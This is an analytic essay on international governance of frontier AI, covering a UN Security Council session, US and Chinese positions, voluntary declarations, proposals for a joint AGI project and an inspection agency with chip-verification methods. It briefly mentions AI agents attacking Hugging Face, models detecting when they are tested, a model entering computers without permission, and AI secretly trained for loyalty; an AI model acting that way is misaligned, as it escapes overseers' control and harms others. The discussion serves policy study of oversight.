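Britain convened the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The meeting France called in September 2026 was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026).

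Altman told the members that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent. Taken literally, that would stop OpenAI from training its next model, because nobody can show that the risk is zero. He also offered a more practical rule, that a company should not train a model unless it can make a strong case that the model will stay under human control. He asked governments for several things:

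- common standards for testing models, assessing risks and keeping human oversight, so that countries can compare evidence and check compliance
- fast reporting of incidents
- secure channels between governments, technical experts and the operators of infrastructure

Altman added that the standards should not protect established companies from new ones. He also said that no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models to force a worldview on everyone else. This was closer to the common good principle than anything in the autumn's joint texts.

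Amodei's requests overlapped with Altman's. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that he asked countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing and for preventing misuse and loss of control. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel, went further. He called for governments to license frontier AI, so that companies would need permission before going ahead, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026).

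Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with the company heads that the world could not rely on them to prevent disaster. He promised that Britain would make the control of AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global standards. Kratsios replied for the United States that such worries were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with a "new global governance structure".

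The session was a briefing, so the members did not vote. A binding resolution would have needed the consent of a government that had just refused. Still, the heads of two leading developers had publicly asked for international rules, which makes it harder for either company to oppose them later.

### The American objection and OpenAI's coalition

President Trump had stated the American position the day before in a speech to the General Assembly. According to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), he said the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He said he did not want to stifle the growth of AI, which he described as bigger than the industrial revolution, and that the Department of Justice would keep watch. In *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, Kovac (2026) notes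 that Trump likened the warnings about AI to those about the climate.

The American position can be defended better than Trump defended it. A body with 193 members could be slow, and its rules would probably bind open societies more tightly than closed ones, because employees and journalists there expose breaches. The country in the lead would also give up the most under a common limit. But these are mainly reasons to keep the group small and to insist on inspection. The Department of Justice can prosecute an American company after an accident, but it can't inspect a laboratory in Hangzhou, and a catastrophe that began there could kill Americans too.

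Kratsios did tell the Council that America wanted its "allies and partners" to share in the benefits. This offer resembles the earlier example of a state that shares only with its friends. It also leaves the American companies and their government free to decide who gets what.

OpenAI has suggested a way to avoid the objection to the UN. On 21 September it called for the United States to lead an international coalition that would coordinate AI standards (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*). Trump would find it hard to call this coalition a globalist scheme, because his own officials would run it. A few states with strong technical agencies could also write testing standards faster than the General Assembly.

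Chinese developers would be outside the coalition unless China joined, and it is unlikely to join one led by the United States. A careful American company would then still face a rival that hadn't accepted the rules. The proposal makes more sense as a first stage, in which allies agree on tests that China could later adopt without accepting American leadership. The American government was already exploring direct contacts with China on AI, including a possible hotline.

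### China's proposals

China, by contrast, presents the UN as the proper place for AI governance. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, is a short official text that touches on each part of the promise.

It states that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It calls for AI that puts people first, and for respect for national sovereignty and local laws. It also calls for AI to remain under human control and supports testing based on a system's level of risk. It opposes exclusive groups and technological monopolies that hold other countries back, and supports talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

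In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and his government suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. According to the official announcement, the organization would help countries cooperate on innovation, narrow the gap in access to AI, and align their rules and technical standards. An action plan published the same day added some detail on safety, such as risk assessments, shared information about threats, and a common testing system.

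These proposals offer poorer countries more than the American ones do, and they acknowledge the risk of losing control. They also suit China's interests. China can use an equal right to develop AI to argue against American limits on selling it advanced chips. The phrase "social system" protects one-party rule from criticism, so the clause on values would let each government apply its own. None of the texts would give foreign inspectors access to a Chinese developer, and a headquarters in Shanghai would give China some influence over the organisation.

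At the Security Council, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against forming a "petty us-vs.-them clique" in technology and urged countries to promote open-source models. Open models spread the benefits of AI because anyone with enough computing power can run them without asking an American company. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. China's preferred way of sharing AI therefore makes it harder to strictly control the most dangerous models, and its official texts don't resolve this conflict.

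### What developing countries ask for

A UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, were party to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Many of these countries want a say in AI governance, as well as the electricity, computing power, trained people and data in their own languages that they need to use AI at all. More than 140 states co-sponsored China's 2024 resolution on these subjects.

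Funding has come slowly. In February 2026 Guterres asked for a $3 billion global fund to build basic AI capacity in developing countries, or less than 50 cents per person there.

Some developing countries also see safety rules as their concern. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, demanded regulation of AI and the large technology companies in his September speech. Liberia's ambassador told the Security Council that hesitation must not lead to "tomorrow's catastrophe". The presidents of Kenya and South Africa signed the leaders' call for stronger oversight "without widening the gap" in access.

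That condition is reasonable, and a negotiator could use it. A poor country with no frontier developer gives up little by supporting strict limits on those that have one. It might offer its support in return for guaranteed access to medical and educational AI, and its vote in the Assembly counts as much as the United States' vote. It has no such influence over the companies unless many countries act together to keep unsafe models out of their markets.

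### The Paris Call, Guterres's deadline and the Manchester Compact

The leaders' call in September had signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. They wanted mandatory testing before a model's release, and evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This is the most specific of the autumn's texts, but The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) notes that neither the United States nor China joined it.

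The Paris Call came seven weeks later. Unlike the September leaders, its sponsors got developers to sign, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral, though Google and Meta did not. But they got fewer governments, only six at first. The keywords of *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) suggest that these were France, Canada, the Netherlands, Norway, Finland and Bahrain.

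The commitments also became softer. Independent evaluation, which had been mandatory in September, was now to happen only "where appropriate". The signatories promised shutdown mechanisms and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA considers the text too weak to be effective. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, but the agreement includes only six countries.

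Guterres wanted something broader and faster. On 23 November he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). In September he had asked the leading countries to share what they learn about new dangers. The deadline helps because governments can be embarrassed for missing it, but Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to hold them to it.

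Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed the Manchester Compact a week later. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) lists four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

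The first guardrail could be demanding as worded. If people must be able to tell when a model is going wrong, a developer would have to stop when its monitoring no longer worked, even if the model behaved well in tests. How demanding the guardrail is will depend largely on the technical standards that Britain's AI Security Institute has promised to publish before the G20 meets in Miami. The compact is weakest on sharing the benefits of AI, because building AI for medicine doesn't ensure that everyone can afford the resulting treatments.

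The G20 is a promising place to negotiate because it includes the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa, and is small enough for bargaining. It works by consensus, so Burnham may have to weaken the text until Washington can sign it, as happened in effect at New Delhi, or go ahead with a smaller group, as Macron did. Narrowing the text would be more useful than weakening it. If Washington and Beijing accepted only the guardrail on reporting incidents, with a deadline in hours and a named office to receive the reports, that would restrain developers more than a vague endorsement of all four.

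### Does soft law harden?

Critics usually object that governments can ignore these texts without penalty. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the September appeals but wanted every country to enforce licensing, hold executives criminally liable for serious harm, and shut unsafe companies out of its market. Defenders reply that treaties often begin as soft law.

The history of the rules on reporting nuclear accidents supports the defenders of voluntary agreements. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on how a state should warn others about an accident that could spread radiation across borders. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet Union did not admit it until Swedish instruments had picked up the radiation. Negotiators already had the guidelines to work from, and they finished a binding convention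 on early notification within five months. The Soviet Union and the United States both signed it.

Non-binding declarations on forests have not led to a global treaty. At the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, many rich countries wanted one, but Malaysia, India and others saw it as an attempt to control their natural resources without paying for them. The governments settled for a statement of principles labelled "Non-legally binding" in its title, and adopted another non-binding text in 2007.

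The difference has a lot to do with how much a state has to give up. Warning the neighbours about an accident takes little effort, and every state wants the same warning in return. A country that leaves a forest standing gives up a lot, while much of the benefit goes to others. On this comparison, incident reporting is the part of the AI declarations most likely to become law, and limits on capability are the least likely, because the leading country would give up the most. Payments or shared access might change that, as they might have for forests.

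States have already written one binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States and Britain signed. The convention shows how demanding obligations can be left out of such a treaty. It exempts national security and gives each government much freedom in how it applies the principles to private companies. This matters because a superintelligence is likely to come from a private company, a national security programme or some combination of the two.

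Chernobyl also shows that it may take a disaster to make voluntary rules binding. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and by early December governments had responded with voluntary promises but no treaty. The attack did far less harm than Chernobyl, so the slower response is not surprising. But governments can't count on an accident that makes them act while still leaving them time to do so.

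## A joint international project to build superintelligence

If several countries built superintelligence together, none would have to fear that another would build it alone. Armstrong and colleagues listed merging projects among the ways to make a race safer, and a joint project would apply that idea to states. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) defines such a project as one that several governments sponsor and meaningfully oversee, and that builds AGI and then superintelligence.

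No joint international project to build superintelligence exists. In October 2026 the United States and 16 other countries endorsed a joint initiative on AI, but building a frontier model together is not one of its aims. According to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026), the aims are faster scientific discovery, more computing power for researchers and new ways of funding science.

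### A laboratory, a monopoly and a company

CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, lets its member states share the cost of machines that none of them would build alone. A "CERN for AI" can mean a laboratory that only studies safety or one that builds AGI itself. Bostrom (2025) considers the second kind in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* and thinks rival powers might accept it more readily than a purely American project. But unlike CERN, which has few secrets to protect, an AGI laboratory would have to stop staff from many countries, some perhaps with diplomatic protection, from taking its secrets home.

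A joint project to build superintelligence would also cost far more than CERN's proposed next collider. Feresin (2026), in *Can CERN's $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?*, reports that funding for the $19bn collider is still unsettled. Forethought expects the largest AI training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, about fifty times as much. A shared laboratory also would not prevent anyone else from building AGI.

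*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an international consortium with the sole right to build superintelligence. Its members would ban all other training runs above 10^24 FLOP and make cloud-computing companies refuse larger jobs. MAGIC would start with models no more capable than existing ones and try to prove them safe. It would then slowly make them more capable, stopping whenever the proof failed. Its first products would be scientific, such as new medicines, which all members could share because knowledge costs almost nothing to copy. *Taking control* (2023) presents the same consortium as a way to avoid human extinction.

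Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether states would agree to their proposal. They expected to lower their threshold of 10^24 FLOP as training methods improved, but Forethought's proposal, little more than two years later, uses a threshold a thousand times higher, 10^27 FLOP.

Intelsat, which several Western governments founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network, worked more like a company with states as shareholders. The states invested money, voted according to their stakes and received a return. An "Intelsat for AGI" would hire a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind to do the technical work. Forethought's proposed treaty combines this form of ownership with a ban like MAGIC's. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a related arrangement, a partnership between private companies and governments allied to the United States.

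### The draft treaty

Forethought's project would have nine founding members. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because the world's chip industry depends on these four countries. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips but would not be a founder, since including it would make China less likely to join. Taiwan and China could buy shares later, as could other countries and large companies.

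The table applies the proposed shares to a year in which the project earns $5 trillion, the same profit as in the earlier windfall clause example.

| Shareholder | Share | Annual profit | Votes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | $2.6 trillion | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | $750 billion | Yes |
| All countries "in good standing" | 10% | $500 billion | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23% | $1.15 trillion | Countries only |

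A country is in good standing if it hasn't trained a model above the threshold without permission or attacked a member. It doesn't have to join or pay. Half of the reserved 10 per cent goes to these countries in equal shares and half in proportion to population. If 190 countries with 8 billion people qualified, Azerbaijan would receive about $160 per person a year and India about $32. Tuvalu, with roughly 10,000 people, would receive more than $130,000 per person, which suggests that the formula needs revising. The money would go to governments, so the girl in Azerbaijan would still depend on her government to pass it on.

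Countries in good standing could also buy access to the project's models and trade in products that AI helped create. Members would promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty. A country that trained a forbidden model would lose these benefits and be excluded from AI-related trade.

Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Every founder's leaders would have access to kill switches that shut down the data centres, in case the United States tried to seize the project once it had AGI. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* concedes that the United States might not accept this. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only those.

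The founders would also divide up the key to the model's encrypted weights, using a method such as Shamir's secret sharing. In a simple version, the secret is where a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each person holds a different point on the line. Any two people can combine their points to draw the line and find the secret, but one point alone reveals nothing about it. With a more complicated curve, recovering the secret can require six of nine points. Dividing the key would protect a model in storage. To run the model, however, the founders would have to decrypt it somewhere, and whoever controlled those computers might be able to copy it.

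The treaty would be temporary, to avoid lock-in. Its members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Lock-in is a concern because, as Forethought's *AGI and World Government* explains, the first AGI project might become so powerful that it was in effect a world government. But if superintelligence arrives a few months after AGI, the temporary rules, which could last for years after that, would govern most of the decisions that matter.

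### What the United States could do alone

Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes. A major decision would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, which means six of the nine. Major decisions include when to release a model and which values to train it to follow.

Suppose the members vote on releasing a new model. For simplicity, assume that the eight smaller founders each hold a 1.875 per cent share, the reserved shares carry votes, and countries have bought all the shares for sale.

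| Who votes in favour | Votes | Founders | As an ordinary decision | As a major decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 52% | 1 of 9 | Passes | Fails |
| The United States and seven other founders | 65.1% | 8 of 9 | Passes | Fails |
| All nine founders | 67% | 9 of 9 | Passes | Passes |
| Everyone except four of the smaller founders | 92.5% | 5 of 9 | Passes | Fails |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | 8 of 9 | Fails | Fails |

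The United States couldn't release the model alone, but it could stop the others from doing so. It could also block any penalty for breaking the treaty, including one against itself, because enforcement counts as a major decision. If the United States broke the treaty, the other founders would have to rely on the kill switches.

The draft's list of major decisions doesn't include starting a larger training run. The United States could therefore order the run that produced superintelligence without any ally's vote, as long as the run complied with a safety policy that had passed with two-thirds of the votes.

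The check on releases is also weaker than it looks, because shares that companies buy carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, countries would hold the other 77 per cent of the project, and the United States' 52 per cent would give it 67.5 per cent of the votes, just over two-thirds. It could also have that share of the votes on the first day, before anyone had bought anything. The main proposal would still require six founders to agree, but the draft treaty at the end of the paper omits that requirement, so under its wording the United States could then release the model or amend the treaty alone.

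### What happened to Intelsat

Forethought chose Intelsat as its model partly because Intelsat worked. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built a satellite network without partners, but it wanted a quick victory over the Soviet Union in the space race and influence in poorer countries. The American telephone company AT&T was planning a system that would mostly have served rich countries.

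Congress passed a law in August 1962, and the founding governments signed an agreement two years later. The United States kept the group small because it feared that the Soviet Union would stall talks at the United Nations. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and the agreement guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5 per cent. Important decisions also needed 12.5 per cent from other members, so at least some Europeans had to agree. If they held out for 60 days, some of these decisions needed only 8.5 per cent, equal to the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously. Their satellites covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

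The United States had accepted temporary terms with a promise to renegotiate, and it kept the promise. The permanent agreement of 1973 limited the country to 40 per cent of the votes, and the American company that had managed the system had lost that role by 1979. The Soviet Union set up a small rival network in 1971, and regional systems and undersea cables later took much of Intelsat's business. Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001.

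Intelsat's history shows that a leading power will sometimes share a valuable technology on terms that let its allies block some decisions. It is weaker evidence that the leader would give up control of AGI on schedule. Everyone in 1964 expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so Washington lost little by conceding votes later. A lead in AGI might grow, and under Forethought's draft the country holding 52 per cent could veto any permanent arrangement. The Soviet network also did not harm Intelsat's members, whereas a small rival AGI project could cause a catastrophe.

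### Open global investment

In Bostrom's 2025 proposal, one or more ordinary companies would build AGI under government regulation, without a new international organisation. People and states everywhere could buy shares in these companies, including states that are the host country's rivals. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies or tax them punitively, and wealthy and powerful shareholders around the world would have a reason to hold the government to that promise.

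Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo" and says he doesn't have very high conviction in it. Anyone with a brokerage account can already own a little of Google's AI work, but Google's founders hold most of the votes. Bostrom would spread both profits and votes more widely, but his example has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If 99 per cent of a company's shares were in the first class and 1 per cent in the third, the holders of that 1 per cent would have 91 per cent of the votes. The design could therefore spread profits around the world while leaving control with a few founders or governments.

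Bostrom argues that open investment would be fairer than an American government project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide, and 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else. This is a good argument against nationalisation but a much weaker one against Forethought's treaty, which gives free shares to every country that complies. Under open investment, people too poor to buy shares would depend on a government or charity to buy some for them. The company's profits would also be taxable mainly in its home country. If several companies competed, though, lower prices could pass some of the gains to customers who owned no shares.

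The treaty would let allied governments block a release. Under open investment, foreign shareholders could vote, but the host government would decide whether a model was safe enough to sell. Bostrom suggests putting some data centres abroad and giving several countries keys that, used together, could shut down the American ones. With those additions, the two proposals would have similar defences against the US government seizing power. Open investment has the advantage that the company and the government can each obstruct the other, while the treaty's project would answer only to governments.

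Intelsat took two years to negotiate and had far less military importance than AGI, so a treaty for a joint AGI project could take longer. Governments could encourage foreign investment in AI companies immediately, and private investors would provide the money. Bostrom adds that a later treaty could strengthen the same companies' position. It makes sense for a government that expects superintelligence within a few years to buy shares now and keep negotiating, since the shares would be worth having even if the talks failed.

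### One project or several

A single project would have no competitors to expose its mistakes. When OpenAI proposed perplexity as a measure of progress, Anthropic had the expertise and a motive to find the measure's weaknesses, and published evidence of them within two weeks. The main concern in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is that a single project would concentrate power. For example, someone might secretly train its AI to be loyal to a particular leader, and with no rival developers, few outsiders would have the skill to notice. People elsewhere might also get less access to AI, because the project wouldn't need to sell its best models to compete.

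The paper considers several safeguards: the project could publish its risk analyses, accept a ban on political lobbying, and let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. But a powerful project could drop these safeguards, whereas competitors limit a company's power without its consent. Forethought tentatively concluded in 2024 that one Western project would probably be worse than several.

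Its 2026 proposal tentatively favours an international project. The two papers can be consistent, because the later one relies on the governments inside the project to check each other. Each would insist on safeguards for fear that another might seize control. This is a good reason to prefer a joint project to a purely American one. It is a weaker answer to the objection about errors, because all nine founders would rely on the same contractor's tests and might all miss the same fault. They could reduce this danger by paying a second company to attack the contractor's models. The proposal's author has also become more hesitant about it, having come to expect that AI will accelerate its own development more slowly and to think that ordinary commercial incentives might solve alignment.

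### Would it speed up development?

The treaty would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so AGI could arrive sooner. Forethought openly accepts this in exchange for a developer far enough ahead of its rivals to pause for months at the dangerous moment.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how excluded countries react. In the Armstrong model, when everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. Suppose pooling computers raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3, but China saw the project as an alliance against it and enmity rose from 0.5 to 1. The leader's safety level would fall from 0.4 to 0.3. The shares and promises for outsiders are supposed to prevent that rise in enmity, and without them the larger training runs look like a mistake. MAGIC avoids the problem in principle,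 since it would build nothing stronger until it had proved its existing models safe. But it needs nearly every country to stop at once.

### Spies and leaks

Involving more governments in a project increases the number of people who might steal the model. But if several companies each build their own, a thief has several chances. If three companies had equally good models, and each had an independent 20 per cent chance of having its weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be about 49 per cent. A joint project would be safer if its own chance of theft was below 49 per cent.

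A single project might not be secure, because it would attract the most determined attacks and could employ more people than all three companies combined. The Manhattan Project, which Hausenloy and colleagues cite as proof that 130,000 people can keep a secret, hid its work on the first atomic bombs from the public, but Soviet spies passed on the design of the plutonium bomb. Hausenloy and colleagues also give a better answer, which is to let many countries join the agreement but only a few take part in the most sensitive research. Most members would then have to trust reports they couldn't check for themselves.

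### Why would the United States join?

The country in the lead has the most to lose by sharing. Forethought replies that the United States would give up little, since it would keep most of the votes and run the project day to day. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the core of the plan is to limit the allies' influence to a few decisions.

In return, the allies would help pay. If investors covered a $1 trillion training run in proportion to their shares, and the countries receiving free shares paid nothing, the US would pay about $578 billion. But private investors pay for such runs now, so even this reduced share would be a huge new expense for the US government. The promise of foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips is a better reason for the US to take part.

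The allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, close their markets to American AI, or build a competing project together, as Europeans did with the aircraft maker Airbus. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power alone can match American or Chinese AI, but that together they can preserve some independence. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) points to their role in the chip supply chain. Such threats would be expensive to carry out, and a government that saw AI as just another useful technology would probably not make them. It might if it expected whoever built AGI first to dominate everyone else, but Washington would then also have more reason to keep AGI for itself.

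Forethought therefore suggests that the other democracies agree on terms among themselves before approaching the United States. The Europeans negotiated as a bloc over Intelsat, after considering a rival system and realising they lacked the technology. This time they have something the Americans need, chipmaking machines that only the Dutch company ASML can yet supply. That advantage will shrink once the United States has enough chips to build AGI.

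## An international agency that licenses and inspects developers

Companies and states would keep building AI separately, and an international agency would check that they followed common rules. A government that refuses to share ownership of its AI projects might still let inspectors in, provided its rivals did too.

The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which checks that countries don't divert peaceful nuclear material to weapons. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed "something like an IAEA" for any effort above a threshold of capability or computing power. The agency could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a model. It could also back an agreement to limit how fast capability grows each year. Companies and open-source projects would not need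 a licence for work below the threshold. The agency would deal only with existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries.

OpenAI suggested that companies could start by voluntarily adopting some of the agency's likely rules, and that individual countries could then make them law. Both steps have begun. Companies have given outside evaluators access, and California's SB 53 makes large developers disclose how they manage risk. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the law also empowers government bodies to verify what the companies report. OpenAI asked for a national framework in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Governments have not yet created the international agency.

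### Certifying countries and controlling chips

An agency that inspected every developer directly would need legal powers in every country with AI developers. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues instead proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries. Each country's regulator would supervise its developers, and the organization would check that the regulator did its job. Similarly, a UN agency audits national aviation authorities, which supervise the airlines. Members could refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries or to sell those countries chips.

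This design needs competent national regulators, and the two most important countries, the United States and China, don't have them, so neither would qualify for certification today. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies with some role in frontier AI and finds that none is clearly responsible for model evaluation or release decisions. It adds that China still lacks a body clearly empowered to evaluate frontier risks.

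The 2025 paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* combines certification with a non-proliferation agreement for chips. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. In the AI version, a country could import advanced chips only if the international agency had certified that country's rules for frontier developers. This would give a country with no frontier developer a reason to join, since it needs chips to run models developed elsewhere.

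In two 2026 articles, the law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly discuss the United States and China, the hardest pair of members for such an agency. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, they argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can constrain development and deployment in ways that governments can verify, report and have independently audited.

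The first claim depends on the second, because each country needs to see that the other is holding back. If inspectors caught nine in ten cheats instead of half, the penalty needed in the earlier prisoner's dilemma would fall from 2 units to about 1.1. Better inspection therefore lets an agreement work with milder punishments, which matters when the parties are too powerful to punish severely.

### What the agency would do

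The agency would first set up a register of large computing sites. Data centre operators would declare how many AI chips they had and report every sale or move. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought governments could set up such a register within a year, although millions of chips already existed and the two researchers knew of no central record of them. New chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. The ban proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would also depend on tracking chips.

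A developer that wanted to train a model above the threshold would then apply for a licence, describing the planned run and its safeguards. The United States has already come close to licensing releases. In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government caused two of the country's most capable models to go offline worldwide for 18 days. Licensing training would let an agency act earlier, before there was a finished model to steal or misuse.

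The agency would test the models that developers train. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that would require developers to measure how much a model helps people obtain weapons of mass destruction. If the risk looked unmanageable, the developer would have to reduce it and test again before deploying the model widely. The agency's testers, like a company's own, would face the difficulty that a model may detect when it is being tested.

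Developers would also report incidents to the agency, under a rule that would need to define "incident" carefully. The European Union already requires reports of serious AI incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* finds that the EU's definition fits frontier models badly. In one case it discusses, the developer would have no duty to report because the incident caused no physical damage. The European Commission has tried to fill the gap by interpreting "serious incidents" to include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model. An international rule would work better if it named the events that developers must report, such as a model entering computers it had no permission to use.

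Finally, the agency or its members would need something to withhold from a country that refused inspection, and chips are the obvious candidate. According to Fudan University in Shanghai, American chip controls on China appeared in May 2026 to be shifting from blanket restriction to selective approval. A government that approves sales selectively could make inspection a condition of sale. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual deal.

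Countries could also restrict access to their markets. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back* suggests that websites and cloud providers in the United States should host only foreign open models that have passed American safety certification. China might then adopt a similar system or rely on the American one.

These threats work best against countries that need foreign chips and customers. They would work less well against China as its own chip industry improved. They would hardly restrain the United States, whose companies design the leading chips, unless the allies that supply chipmaking machines joined in. If the United States alone decided who got chips, the rules would bind it, the country in the lead, less tightly than everyone else.

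### What inspectors could check

Scher and Thiergart ask how two governments that distrust each other could verify an agreement on AI, assuming that either might spend billions of dollars to cheat. They work through three example goals, which they chose to illustrate the available methods rather than to propose the best treaty. The times in the table are their estimates from November 2024.

| What inspectors want to know | Mostly possible with existing technology | Needs more development |
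|---|---|---|
| Where are the AI chips? | Registries, counts on site, security cameras, satellite images | Chips that prove their own location (2–4 years) |
| Are known chips doing a large training run? | Records of use, limits on links between chips, inspectors who read the code | Repeating part of the work in a trusted data centre (1–5 years), a secure monitoring processor (2–5 years) |
| Are a model's test results genuine? | Inspectors who watch the tests | Secure hardware that proves which model took the test (1–4 years) |

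**Locating chips.** Inspectors could visit a declared data centre, compare a sample of its chips with the registry, and install cameras to show that nobody moved the chips afterwards. Chips could eventually help confirm their own locations by answering signals from servers in known places. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A government might prefer this to a visit because it would reveal only a rough location, but inspectors would have to be sure that the reply came from the right chip.

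A data centre's operator can rule out a large training run by showing that the chips were doing something else. The operator keeps a record detailed enough for someone to repeat the work, and a second data centre repeats short pieces of it and checks that the results match. The second data centre could report only "yes" or "no" and reveal nothing else about the model. However, both governments would have to trust it with some of their most valuable secrets.

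The other way is to show that the chips couldn't have taken part. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange a lot of data, whereas a small group can answer customers' questions with only text going in and out. Engineers could therefore divide a data centre into pods of perhaps 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links between pods. Inspectors could check the cabling without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most effective methods if governments need verification soon. However, the slow links might also prevent permitted work with images or video, and changes in training methods could make the limits obsolete.

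An evaluator needs to know that the model it tests is the one the developer deploys. A computer can calculate a short code, called a hash, from a model's weights. If the hashes from testing and deployment match, and the hardware reporting them is secure, the weights are the same. Scher and Thiergart thought the problem of confirming this match was nearly solved in principle. They were less hopeful about making the tests informative, which is a scientific problem that better hardware won't solve.

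On-site inspectors can substitute for most of the missing technology. They can read the code themselves instead of relying on a monitoring processor, and watch a test instead of relying on secure hardware to report on it. Governments could also combine inspection with technology. An inspector might read the code once while measuring the chips' power use, and afterwards check only that the power use still fits the same pattern. The inspector would have to return whenever the company changed its work substantially.

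Staff are another source of evidence. Whistleblower programmes and confidential interviews need no new technology, and they can cover promises that no instrument can check, such as a company's promise to follow its own safety rules. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

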